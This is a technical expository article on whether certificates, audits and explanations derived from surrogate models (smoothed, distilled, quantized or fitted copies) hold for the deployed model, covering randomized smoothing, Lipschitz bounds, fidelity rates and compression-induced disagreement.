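# Whether conclusions about a smoothed or simplified model hold for the model that is deployed

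## Surrogates, and what it means for a conclusion to carry over

A surrogate model is a model that people study in place of another one. Engineers have long used surrogates to replace simulations that take much more computation to run. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) defines a surrogate as an approximation made from a finite number of input-output pairs, so it can be wrong at any point between them. In research on neural networks, the surrogate may be a noise-averaged version of the network, a small decision tree fitted to its answers, a compressed copy, or a copy with some internal parts replaced by ones that a person can interpret. Researchers certify, audit or explain the surrogate, and the result is then often treated as true of the deployed model, the one that answers users. Sometimes it is true of both. Let f be the deployed model and g the surrogate. A conclusion about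 g carries over if it is also true of f.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes on examples. A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, such as a pixel value in an image. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes.

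*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly visible change to a correctly classified image could make the network misclassify it, and called the altered input an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one can be made by computing the gradient once and moving every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, this moves the score by ε·m·n, so with enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. Random changes of the same size raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. This difference is a large part of why a noise-averaged model can mislead people about the original.

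### Why not study the deployed model itself?

One reason is size. Formal verification proves something about every input in a region, whereas a test runs the network on a single input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recount that this problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units (units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero). A verifier that must always reach an answer may need exponential time, and the leading tools also run out of graphics-card memory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. Several networks in their competition had fewer than 100,000 parameters, and the largest had 138 million. A language model with 70 billion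 parameters is about 500 times that size.

Some of the competition networks are stand-ins for other models. The team that proposed the vision transformers, a type of image network, cut them down to two or three layers so that they could be verified at all. Another benchmark is based on a database index that was originally a tree of networks, with a switch that picks the next network to run. The verification tools handled the switch badly or not at all, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job, and a proof about that network is a proof about a surrogate for the original index.

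People also use surrogates because real networks are hard to explain. To find out which pixels mattered, they often start from the gradient, but a real network's gradient can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and the resulting picture looks like static. Averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the image gives a much more readable picture. The network's internals are also hard to read, since a person can't tell from a list of parameters what each one is for.

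Many models are also closed. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that most tools for studying a network's internals need full access to it, while the interfaces to most widely used language models offer, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. The Claude and GPT-5 families did not offer even that. Outsiders therefore study an open model and hope that the findings transfer to the closed one.

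### Kinds of surrogate

Smoothing replaces a model's output at an input with its average, or majority vote, over random changes to that input. The changes are usually Gaussian noise, which adds to each number in the input a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier g(x) as the class that the base classifier f returns most often for x plus noise. *Denoised smoothing* (Salman) illustrates this with a photograph of an elephant. The base classifier f labels four of six noisy copies "elephant" and two "cup", so g returns "elephant".

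A fitted simple model is a linear formula or small decision tree that reproduces the deployed model's outputs, either everywhere or near one input. The best-known local method is LIME. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes LIME as picking the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the mismatch between the deployed model f and g, π gives more weight to points near the input in question, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

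A distilled copy, or student, is a second network trained on the outputs of the first, its teacher. A compressed, or quantized, copy is the same network with its parameters stored in fewer bits. Often the original is audited and the compressed copy is deployed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compared an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 with a full-precision reference. Their output probabilities differed by more than 0.1 in total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any set of outcomes) in 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.017% for an ordinary 16-bit run. Such differences can matter to an audit. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) planted a preference for pandas in a small language model, which then named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time at 16 bits and 64% at 4 bits.

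A replacement model is a copy of a network in which researchers have replaced some internal parts with more readable ones trained to imitate them. They trace a computation through the readable parts and treat that trace as an account of the original network.

For all of these, the usual measure of quality is fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the deployed model's on a stated set of inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as the share of examples on which the two agree or, under a probability distribution, one minus the disagreement rate. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, since fidelity treats the deployed model's answer as correct even when it is wrong. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation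 Really Work?* (2021), extra synthetic training images made a student with exactly the same architecture as its teacher more faithful to the teacher but less accurate on the test set. Perfect fidelity is rare even when student and teacher share an architecture, and such students in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) never reached 100% agreement with their teachers.

### Rate, worst-case and explanatory claims

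How much fidelity is enough depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A rate claim is about how often something happens over a stated distribution of inputs, for example that a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests users send. A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set, for example that no change to a given image below a certain size alters the model's answer. A certificate is a proof of such a claim, or a statement of it with a known error probability, and the certified radius is the size of change up to which the claim holds. An explanatory claim is about which inputs or internal steps produce an output, for example that a loan model refused an applicant because of a postcode.

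Sampling can establish a rate claim. If a model causes harm on 1% of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all produce harmless responses is 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this calculation to argue that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. No number of harmless responses proves a worst-case claim, because the model may fail on prompts nobody sampled. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model, did well in ordinary testing, but mathematical analysis found regions where they failed without requiring anyone to write adversarial prompts.

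Explanatory claims can fail even when the outputs match. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that a model fitted to imitate another may perform almost identically but use completely different features. In a similar comparison, Chlenski and colleagues tested pairs of language models on yes-or-no reading questions, measuring the models' confidence in each answer and how deleting one sentence at a time changed it. The median r² (the share of variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for) was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. Participants in the workshop covered by the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) held that a model that gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. If so, taking an explanation from the wrong model is itself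 a safety problem.

### One interval on a line

A small example shows that one of the three kinds of claim can hold while another fails. Let f be a model that takes a number x and outputs "unsafe" when x is between 0.500 and 0.501, and "safe" otherwise. Suppose that "safe" is always the right answer and that users' inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let g be the majority vote of f under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

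The share of noisy copies of x on which f answers "unsafe" is the chance that the noise carries x into the interval:

u(x) = Φ((0.501 − x)/σ) − Φ((0.500 − x)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve (σ = 1) falls below t. This share is largest at the midpoint of the interval, and even there it is only about 0.004. At least 99.6% of the votes are for "safe" at every x, so g answers "safe" everywhere. The vote could go the other way only if σ were below about 0.00074, which is less than the width of the interval.

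The error rates nearly agree. f is wrong on 0.1% of inputs and g on none, so an auditor who reported g's error rate as f's would be off by a tenth of a percentage point. Testing f directly on 520 random inputs would often do no better, because the test would miss the interval 59% of the time. But the agreement depends on the input distribution. If somebody discovers the interval and sends half of all inputs there, f's error rate rises to 50% while g's stays at zero.

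The claim "always safe" is true of g but false of f. A certificate for g at x = 0.499 is correct, but changing x by 0.001 flips f's output. Higher fidelity doesn't help, because the worst-case claim about f is still false even if the interval where the two models disagree shrinks to a billionth of the inputs.

The explanation goes wrong because the slope of the smoothed share u(x) does not show where f is sensitive. What f does depends entirely on the two edges of the interval. The slope of f cannot be used to find them, because it is zero everywhere else and undefined at the edges. Difficulties like this lead people to smooth a model. The smoothed share has a slope at every point, but that slope is steepest, at about 0.024, near x = 0.40 and x = 0.60, a hundred interval-widths from the edges. At the edges it is about 0.0002. An analyst who used the slope of u to find sensitive points would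 therefore pick two places where f does not change.

Smoothing preserves some information. The curve u(x) is a low bump centred on the interval, and an analyst who knew σ could work out the total width of the "unsafe" region from the bump's height. But ten slivers, each a tenth as wide and all within a hundredth of the same spot, would produce almost the same bump, so the analyst couldn't determine how many edges there are or where they lie.

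Trained networks can resemble the example that is wrong only on one thin interval. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds, and their measurements on handwritten digits fit this description. Changes chosen for each of three nonlinear networks, with an average size of 0.058 to 0.086 per pixel, made those networks wrong on every image. Larger Gaussian noise, of size 0.1, produced errors of only 0%, 0% and 0.8%. Training on noise gave little protection against adversarial examples. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed images still got 86% to 90% of them wrong, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of network trained on adversarial examples.

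*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives an extreme example of pockets, a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and errs only on the rational ones. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so random tests never find a mistake, yet there are mistakes arbitrarily close to every input. Gaussian smoothing removes all of them except at zero, where the vote ties, and leaves a disagreement rate of exactly zero. The paper also raises the reasonable question of why training would produce such a strange rule. The pockets illustrate how averages can hide failures but do not explain where the failures come from.

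### Deploying the smoothed model

The difficulty disappears if g is the model that answers users. Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem about the smoothed classifier. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the model as "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier, which then receives the certificate. If an operator runs the vote on every query, the theorem applies directly to the deployed model, apart from a small chance of error from counting a finite number of votes.

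The main reason to run f instead of the smoothed model is that it takes far less computation. Running f takes one pass through the network, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Voting without a certificate took them only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images. More recent set-ups still need about 2,000 passes per input according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), up to 10,000 according to *RRISE* (Park, 2026), and typically tens of thousands according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). All three papers treat this as an obstacle to deployment.

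Smoothing also reduces accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which were trained on noisy images for this purpose, correctly classified 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Salman smoothed an off-the-shelf image classifier without modifying it and reports that, on a standard set of small photographs, only 7% of test images got a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.25 (the overall length of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Placing a separately trained noise remover in front of the same classifier raised this to 45%.

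Some newer methods reduce computation by weakening the claim. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that needs much less computation, which reduces the total for an ImageNet image from 2,000 passes to 51, including 50 for the vote. In exchange, the guarantee holds on average over future inputs rather than for each approved input. The test approves an answer that an attacker has flipped in at most 5% of cases, but this bound doesn't give an operator certainty about any particular input.

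## How far a surrogate can differ: bounds on outputs, rates and gradients

An operator who lacks the resources to run the smoothed model will run the original model, f, instead. Anyone who studied the smoothed model then needs to know how much f can differ from it. Mathematical bounds limit this difference, but most depend on assumptions about f that are often false or impossible to check for large networks.

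### The Lipschitz bound on an averaged score

Take one class and let f(x) be the network's score for it, where the input x is a list of d numbers. The Gaussian-smoothed score is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)]

where z is a list of d independent draws from the standard bell curve and E means the average over those draws. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed this average for a different purpose, which was to minimise functions that exist only as old software returning values without gradients. The results hold for any function that meets their conditions, including a network's score.

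Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, so that its output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. A noisy copy x + σz lies at distance σ‖z‖ from x, where ‖z‖ is the length of z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Its score therefore differs from f(x) by at most Lσ‖z‖. Each of the d entries of z has an average square of 1, so the average of ‖z‖² is d, and the average of ‖z‖ is at most √d. This gives

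|f_σ(x) − f(x)| ≤ Lσ√d

a bound that *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) also proves.

Smoothing can lower the top score and raise the runner-up by at most Lσ√d each, so f and its smoothed version pick the same class whenever the margin (the gap between the two highest scores) is above 2Lσ√d. The margin can be measured on either model, but L has to be the Lipschitz constant of the deployed model.

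The condition is hard to meet for images. For a colour image of the usual ImageNet size, d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so √d is about 388. Cohen and colleagues used noise levels from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, which makes σ√d between 97 and 388. If the scores are probabilities, the margin can't exceed 1, and at σ = 0.25 the condition requires L to be below 1/194, or about 0.005. Raising a class's probability from 0 to 1 would then take a change of length at least 194, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Two unrelated photographs are usually closer than that, so a classifier that met the condition usually couldn't assign them to different classes with certainty.

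Real networks are much more sensitive. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the slope of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at ImageNet training images. The steepest slopes they found were about 220 to 262, depending on how many images they included. At L = 220 and σ = 0.25, the margin would have to exceed 40,000.

Even those values are only lower limits on L, because a network may be steeper at untested inputs. Computing L exactly is NP-hard. The simplest upper limit is the product of all the layers' constants, and for the larger ResNet-50 it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower limit. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower limit is much closer to the truth for realistic inputs. When they blended pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, the slopes they found grew by less than a factor of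 two. In a toy problem with two inputs, where they could sample the whole region densely, the steepest slope was 144, against a lower limit of 136 and an upper limit of 389. These results are decent evidence about typical inputs, but a worst-case claim requires a proven upper limit.

Language models are even harder to bound. Standard attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unrestricted. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and constrained the weights throughout training to obtain a finite bound. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens (word pieces) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A constrained model that matched the ordinary one had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.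 Yet on one batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is so large mostly because it multiplies worst cases that never occur together.

A failed margin condition is weak evidence that f and f_σ disagree, because the full factor of √d is needed only if the score rises in every direction at once, as it does at the tip of a cone. Smoothing changes a score that is shaped like a V along one direction and flat along all the others by only 0.8Lσ at the bottom of the V, however many inputs there are. More generally, if a score depends on only k directions, k can replace d in the bound, but it is difficult to prove that a trained network has such a k.

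The bound also applies only to averaged scores. Randomized smoothing by majority vote counts labels instead, and a label has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary between two classes. An average and a vote can pick different classes. Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.51 on 60% of noisy copies and 0 on the rest. A wins the vote, but its average probability is about 0.31, so B wins on averaged scores. The two methods can't disagree when the margin of f is above 2Lσ√d, because slightly more than half of all noise vectors are shorter than σ√d and none of those can change the label.

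### The second-order estimate

Around most inputs a score rises in some directions and falls in others, and in an average these changes partly cancel. The Lipschitz bound ignores the cancellation. If f is smooth near x, a better estimate comes from expanding it:

f(x + σz) ≈ f(x) + σ∇f(x)·z + (σ²/2) zᵀHz

Here ∇f is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each input number changes. The gradient term averages to zero because z and −z are equally likely. In the last term, products of two different entries of z average to zero and squares average to one, so only the diagonal of H remains:

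f_σ(x) − f(x) ≈ (σ²/2) tr H(x)

where tr H, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Smoothing therefore lowers peaks, where the trace is negative, and fills in valleys. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, describe the same thing as heat flow: f_σ is the temperature after one unit of time if f is the starting temperature and heat spreads at a rate of σ²/2 times the trace. A trace of zero doesn't mean that f is flat, though. At a saddle that curves up in one direction and equally down in another, the two effects cancel, and smoothing leaves the score where it was.

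Nesterov shows that the estimate's error is at most (σ³/3)·L₂·(d + 3)^(3/2) if the Hessian changes no faster than a rate L₂. For an ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, this bound is about 304,000 times L₂.

Networks made of ReLU units do not meet the condition, because they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. The Hessian is zero on each piece, so the estimate predicts no change. A single ReLU unit outputs zero at x = −0.1, but with σ = 0.1 its smoothed value there is 0.0083, because some noisy copies of x land above the kink at zero. In a large network, noise of total length 97 moves an image across many kinks, so curvature at the original image is a poor guide to the average output.

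### Smoothing as a filter

Waves show more clearly which features of f disappear. Let f(x) = sin(ωx), where a larger ω means faster oscillation. Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the wave in place but shrinks its height:

f_σ(x) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx)

| Length of one full wave | σω | Height that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63σ | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 6.3σ | 1 | 61% |
| 3.1σ | 2 | 14% |
| 2.1σ | 3 | 1.1% |
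| σ | 6.3 | 0.0000003% |

For slow waves, the second-order estimate, 1 − σ²ω²/2, agrees with the true factor. At σω = 3, the estimate is −3.5, but the true factor is 0.011.

Smoothing leaves linear functions unchanged because the noise's effects on the output average to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed two-class linear classifier is identical to its base classifier, so any conclusion about one holds for the other. Most problems with smoothed surrogates come from structure much finer than the noise scale σ.

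An analyst could in theory recover the fine structure by dividing each wave by the known factor by which smoothing shrinks it, but the smoothed score has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. The random error of an average over N copies of a wave is about 0.7/√N. Reducing this error to the height of the smoothed wave takes about 4,000 copies at σω = 3, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for a wave of length σ.

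A score can vary rapidly across images even if changing any one pixel barely affects it. For example, a score could be a wave that depends equally on all 150,528 numbers in an image, with a total frequency ω of 12, so that σω = 3 at σ = 0.25. Changing one number from 0 to 1 shifts the wave by about a 200th of a cycle. But changing every number by 1/255, one brightness step, shifts it by almost three full cycles if all the changes push the same way. Smoothing reduces the wave to 1.1% of its original amplitude, so an invisible change can take the deployed score from its highest value to its lowest while the smoothed score barely moves. The same additive effect is behind the adversarial examples of Goodfellow and colleagues.

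### From disagreement to rates

Suppose f and g give different answers on a share ε of inputs. Then the rate of any event that depends only on the input and the answer, such as a refusal or a mistake, differs by at most ε between the two models, because the event can happen under one and not the other only where their answers differ. This bound requires no assumption about Lipschitz constants or curvature. For example, if a surrogate with 98% fidelity refuses 30% of loan applicants, the deployed model refuses between 28% and 32% of them.

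If the two models disagree on a share ε of all inputs, their rates within a group that makes up a share π of the inputs can differ by up to ε/π, because all the disagreements may fall inside the group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority and the models disagree about 200 applicants. If all 200 are in the minority, the surrogate may refuse 300 of the 1,000 while the deployed model refuses 500. An auditor using the surrogate would then report a refusal rate of 30% instead of 50%, and could not detect the error from the overall fidelity of 98%.

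| Group's share of inputs | Largest gap at 98% fidelity | Largest gap at 99.9% fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 1 point |
| 1% | 100 points | 10 points |

A change in who uses the model can raise the disagreement rate in the same way. If no kind of input becomes more than K times as common as it was when fidelity was measured, the rate is at most Kε. Restricting attention to a group that makes up a share π of inputs gives K = 1/π. Sending half of all inputs to the "unsafe" interval in the earlier example gives K = 500.

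The auditor can fix this by measuring fidelity inside the group, on inputs from the population the claim is about. If f and g agree on all of 300 randomly chosen members, the auditor can be 95% confident that f and g disagree on no more than about 1% of the group. This check is easy when the auditor can query the deployed model and knows who is in the group, but it doesn't help with groups that nobody thought to check.

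Two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many inputs, so disagreement needs to be measured separately. If each model is right 70% of the time, they can disagree on up to 60% of inputs, which happens when their mistakes never coincide. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found a milder case in compressed language models. Accuracy stayed close to the original's because similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

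In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. Felicio ran each copy on the same text as its original and counted how often the most likely next token changed. This flip rate was close to the average total variation between the two sets of next-token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. In a later test on three new models, the ratio stayed within its expected range for 37 of 38 compressed copies, although it fell below one on code for two of the models.

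Many compression reports instead give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is harder to convert into a disagreement rate. A small change to a model's scores moves the margin in proportion to the size of the change but moves the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the disagreement rate grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The multiplier on that square root varied from 0.130 to 0.565 across pairs of model and text collection, so a reported KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens change.

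Felicio explains the flips by the margin, the gap between the top two candidates. A token changes only if compression shrinks its margin by more than the margin's original size, and compression shrinks margins about as often as it widens them. For small changes, the flip rate is therefore about half the density of margins near zero times the average size of the shift. If 2% of tokens have margins below 0.1 and the average shift is 0.1, about 1% of tokens flip.

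Disagreements between a model and its compressed copy are spread unevenly over inputs. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the losses from 4-bit compression fell disproportionately on inputs where the full model already had low confidence. A group whose inputs are unusually hard for the model can therefore expect more than its share of disagreements, though probably not all of them. The copy may also be confident on inputs where the original was not. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong.

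Wu and colleagues also measured how often three language models preferred a stereotyped answer before and after compression. In some cases the overall score barely changed, while scores for some demographic groups shifted substantially in opposite directions. The overall score is an average over groups, so a ten-point rise in one group cancels a ten-point fall in another of equal size. An audit of the full-precision model could therefore give an accurate estimate of the compressed model's overall bias but inaccurate estimates for both groups.

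### Worst-case claims need a bound at every input

The disagreement rate ε does not limit how much f and g can differ at any particular input, since even ε = 0 allows them to differ on a set of inputs with probability zero. A worst-case claim about g carries over to f only with a limit that holds everywhere in the set the claim covers. If, everywhere in that set, every score of f is within η of the matching score of g and g's margin is above 2η, then f and g give the same label at every input in the set. The Lipschitz bound gives η = Lσ√d, which would be very useful if L were small.

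For other surrogates, sampling is a practical way to get η when the model has only one or two input variables. If f and g both have Lipschitz constant L and agree exactly at a set of test points, their scores can differ by at most 2Lr at any input within distance r of a test point. With 150,528 input variables this is infeasible, because a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, and an image in the middle of a grid cell is still 19 units from the nearest one. Proofs about every input therefore have to use the structure of the network itself, as formal verifiers do, or concern a model that is smooth by construction.

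### Close outputs, distant slopes

Explanations often rely on gradients, and here even a uniform bound on outputs is not enough. Add a small fast wave to a function:

f(x) = g(x) + ε·sin(x/ε²)

Suppose the deployed model is f(x) = g(x) + ε·sin(x/ε²), where g is the surrogate and ε > 0. Their outputs differ by at most ε at every x. The slope of the added wave is (1/ε)·cos(x/ε²), so the slopes of f and g differ by up to 1/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. If g(x) = x and ε = 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.01, but the slope of g is 1 everywhere while the slope of f ranges from −99 to 101. The slope of f is negative at nearly half of all inputs, so someone who used g to predict whether a small increase in x raises or lowers f would be wrong about half the time.

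*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains the effect in terms of frequencies. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave's height by its frequency ω, so small, fast waves can dominate. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ shrinks fast waves the most. Together, the two steps multiply each wave's height by ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ, so σ determines which level of detail an explanation shows.

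Limiting curvature also limits how much the slopes can differ. Suppose f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, and the slope of their difference changes by at most K per unit of distance. A large slope difference would then persist long enough to push the outputs more than ε apart. Over a step of length r in each direction, the slope difference can be at most ε/r + Kr/2, and the best choice of r gives a limit of √(2εK). With K = 1 and ε = 0.01, the slopes agree to within about 0.14. The limit still allows the fast wave's large slopes because its K is 1/ε³, or a million for the same ε.

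For Gaussian smoothing, Nesterov bounds the distance between the gradients of f and f_σ by (σ/2)·L₁·(d + 3)^(3/2), where L₁ is the most the gradient of f can change per unit of distance. The gradient of f_σ is the average of the gradients of f at the noisy copies of the input, so the argument that gave Lσ√d for outputs gives a tighter bound of L₁σ√d for gradients. At ImageNet size and σ = 0.25, the tighter bound is 97·L₁ and Nesterov's is 7.3 million times L₁. Neither bound applies to a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at every kink and so no finite L₁ exists. As *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out, ordinary training gives no reason to expect a network's derivatives to vary smoothly.

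*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* shows that if the deployed model f has Lipschitz constant L, the gradient of the smoothed model f_σ changes by at most L/σ per unit of distance, even where the gradient of f jumps. Stable gradients in the surrogate therefore come from the smoothing and are no evidence that the deployed model's gradients are stable. Nesterov proves that the Lipschitz constant of f_σ is at most that of f, so a limit on the deployed model's sensitivity also holds for the surrogate. But an auditor who studies only the surrogate gets a limit on the surrogate's sensitivity, which the deployed model may exceed.

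Without a limit on curvature, one can still make a weaker claim about finite changes. If the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, then the effect of moving x by a distance r differs between them by at most 2ε, and the average slope over that distance differs by at most 2ε/r. For the fast wave with ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the average slope of f is between 0.8 and 1.2, close to the slope of g. Raising x by 0.1 therefore raises the output of both functions by about 0.1. This may also be what the person asking for an explanation wanted to know, since an applicant who asks about income usually has a raise of a specific size in mind.

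## What a randomized smoothing certificate proves, and about which model

Randomized smoothing proves worst-case claims without needing a limit on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. It works for any base classifier f and needs only the share of noisy copies of an input that f assigns to each class. The claim is about g, the majority vote over those copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes g as a "newly constructed model". An operator who certifies g but answers users with a single pass through f needs to know how much of the claim still holds for f.

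### From a vote share to a radius

Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, and let p_A be the probability that f returns it on any one copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p_A is above one half, g returns A at every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The radius is zero when A gets half the votes, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. If the runner-up's share p_B is also known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is never smaller than the radius computed from p_A alone.

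The proof considers how badly the vote could change if the input moves by δ, a shift of length r. The noisy copies of x and those of x + δ come from two overlapping bell curves, so the answers f gives around x limit the answers it can give around x + δ. Imagine an opponent who may design f freely, as long as A keeps its share p_A around x, and who wants A to get as few votes as possible around x + δ. The opponent should place the A answers on points that are common around x and rare around x + δ. How common a point is around one centre relative to the other depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The opponent's best design is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and another class on the far side. With that design, the share for A around x + δ is

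Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

and this is above one half exactly when r is less than R.

Suppose p_A is at least 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is about 0.64. A change of that length could move one colour value in an image by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each.

| Length of the shift | Lowest possible share of votes for A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
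| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

No method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any shift longer than the radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same shares whose vote changes. For a particular base classifier, the vote may still stay the same over a much longer distance than the certified radius. They give the example of a classifier on the number line that returns one class inside an interval and another everywhere else. Its vote is the same at every input, yet the certified radius can be made arbitrarily small by choosing the interval's width.

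### Counting a finite number of votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise it abstains. To reach a bound of 0.9, as in the example, the class needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes.

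An operator who certifies a million inputs could therefore expect up to a thousand false certificates.

The number of votes also limits the radius. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No input can get a larger radius with that many votes, even if f returns A everywhere. Doubling the limit to 7.6σ would take roughly 500 trillion votes.

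The quicker procedure, which classifies users' inputs without computing a radius, abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet, raising the number of noisy copies of each image from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions from 12% of images to 1%. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed model g misclassified.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can still make the procedure abstain, although the operator is protected from wrong answers. The theorem keeps A's share of the votes above one half, but the margin can be small. In the example, a shift of 0.6 may reduce the share to 53%. With two classes and 100 copies, the procedure answers only if the winner gets at least 67 votes, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time.

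### What follows for the base classifier with noise

The certificate does prove that, at every input less than a distance R from x, f returns A more than half the time when fresh noise is added to that input.

An operator could therefore add noise once, run f once, and keep part of the guarantee with almost no extra computation. In the example, a single noisy pass returns A at least 90% of the time at x and at least 68% of the time after a shift of 0.4. This is weak protection against someone who can try repeatedly. If the rate after the shift is 68%, ten attempts with fresh noise have a 98% chance of producing at least one answer other than A.

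### A certified input where the base classifier is wrong

The certificate proves nothing about f without noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the bounds depend only on the vote share and the length of the shift, regardless of the network's architecture or the input. The calculation doesn't use f's answer at x itself. In a space with many dimensions, that answer also has practically no effect on the vote share, because noisy copies of x almost never fall near x.

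Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a photograph a distance of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, and 99.7% of noisy copies lie between 13.3 and 14.4 from the original. The chance that a copy lands within 0.5 of the original is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

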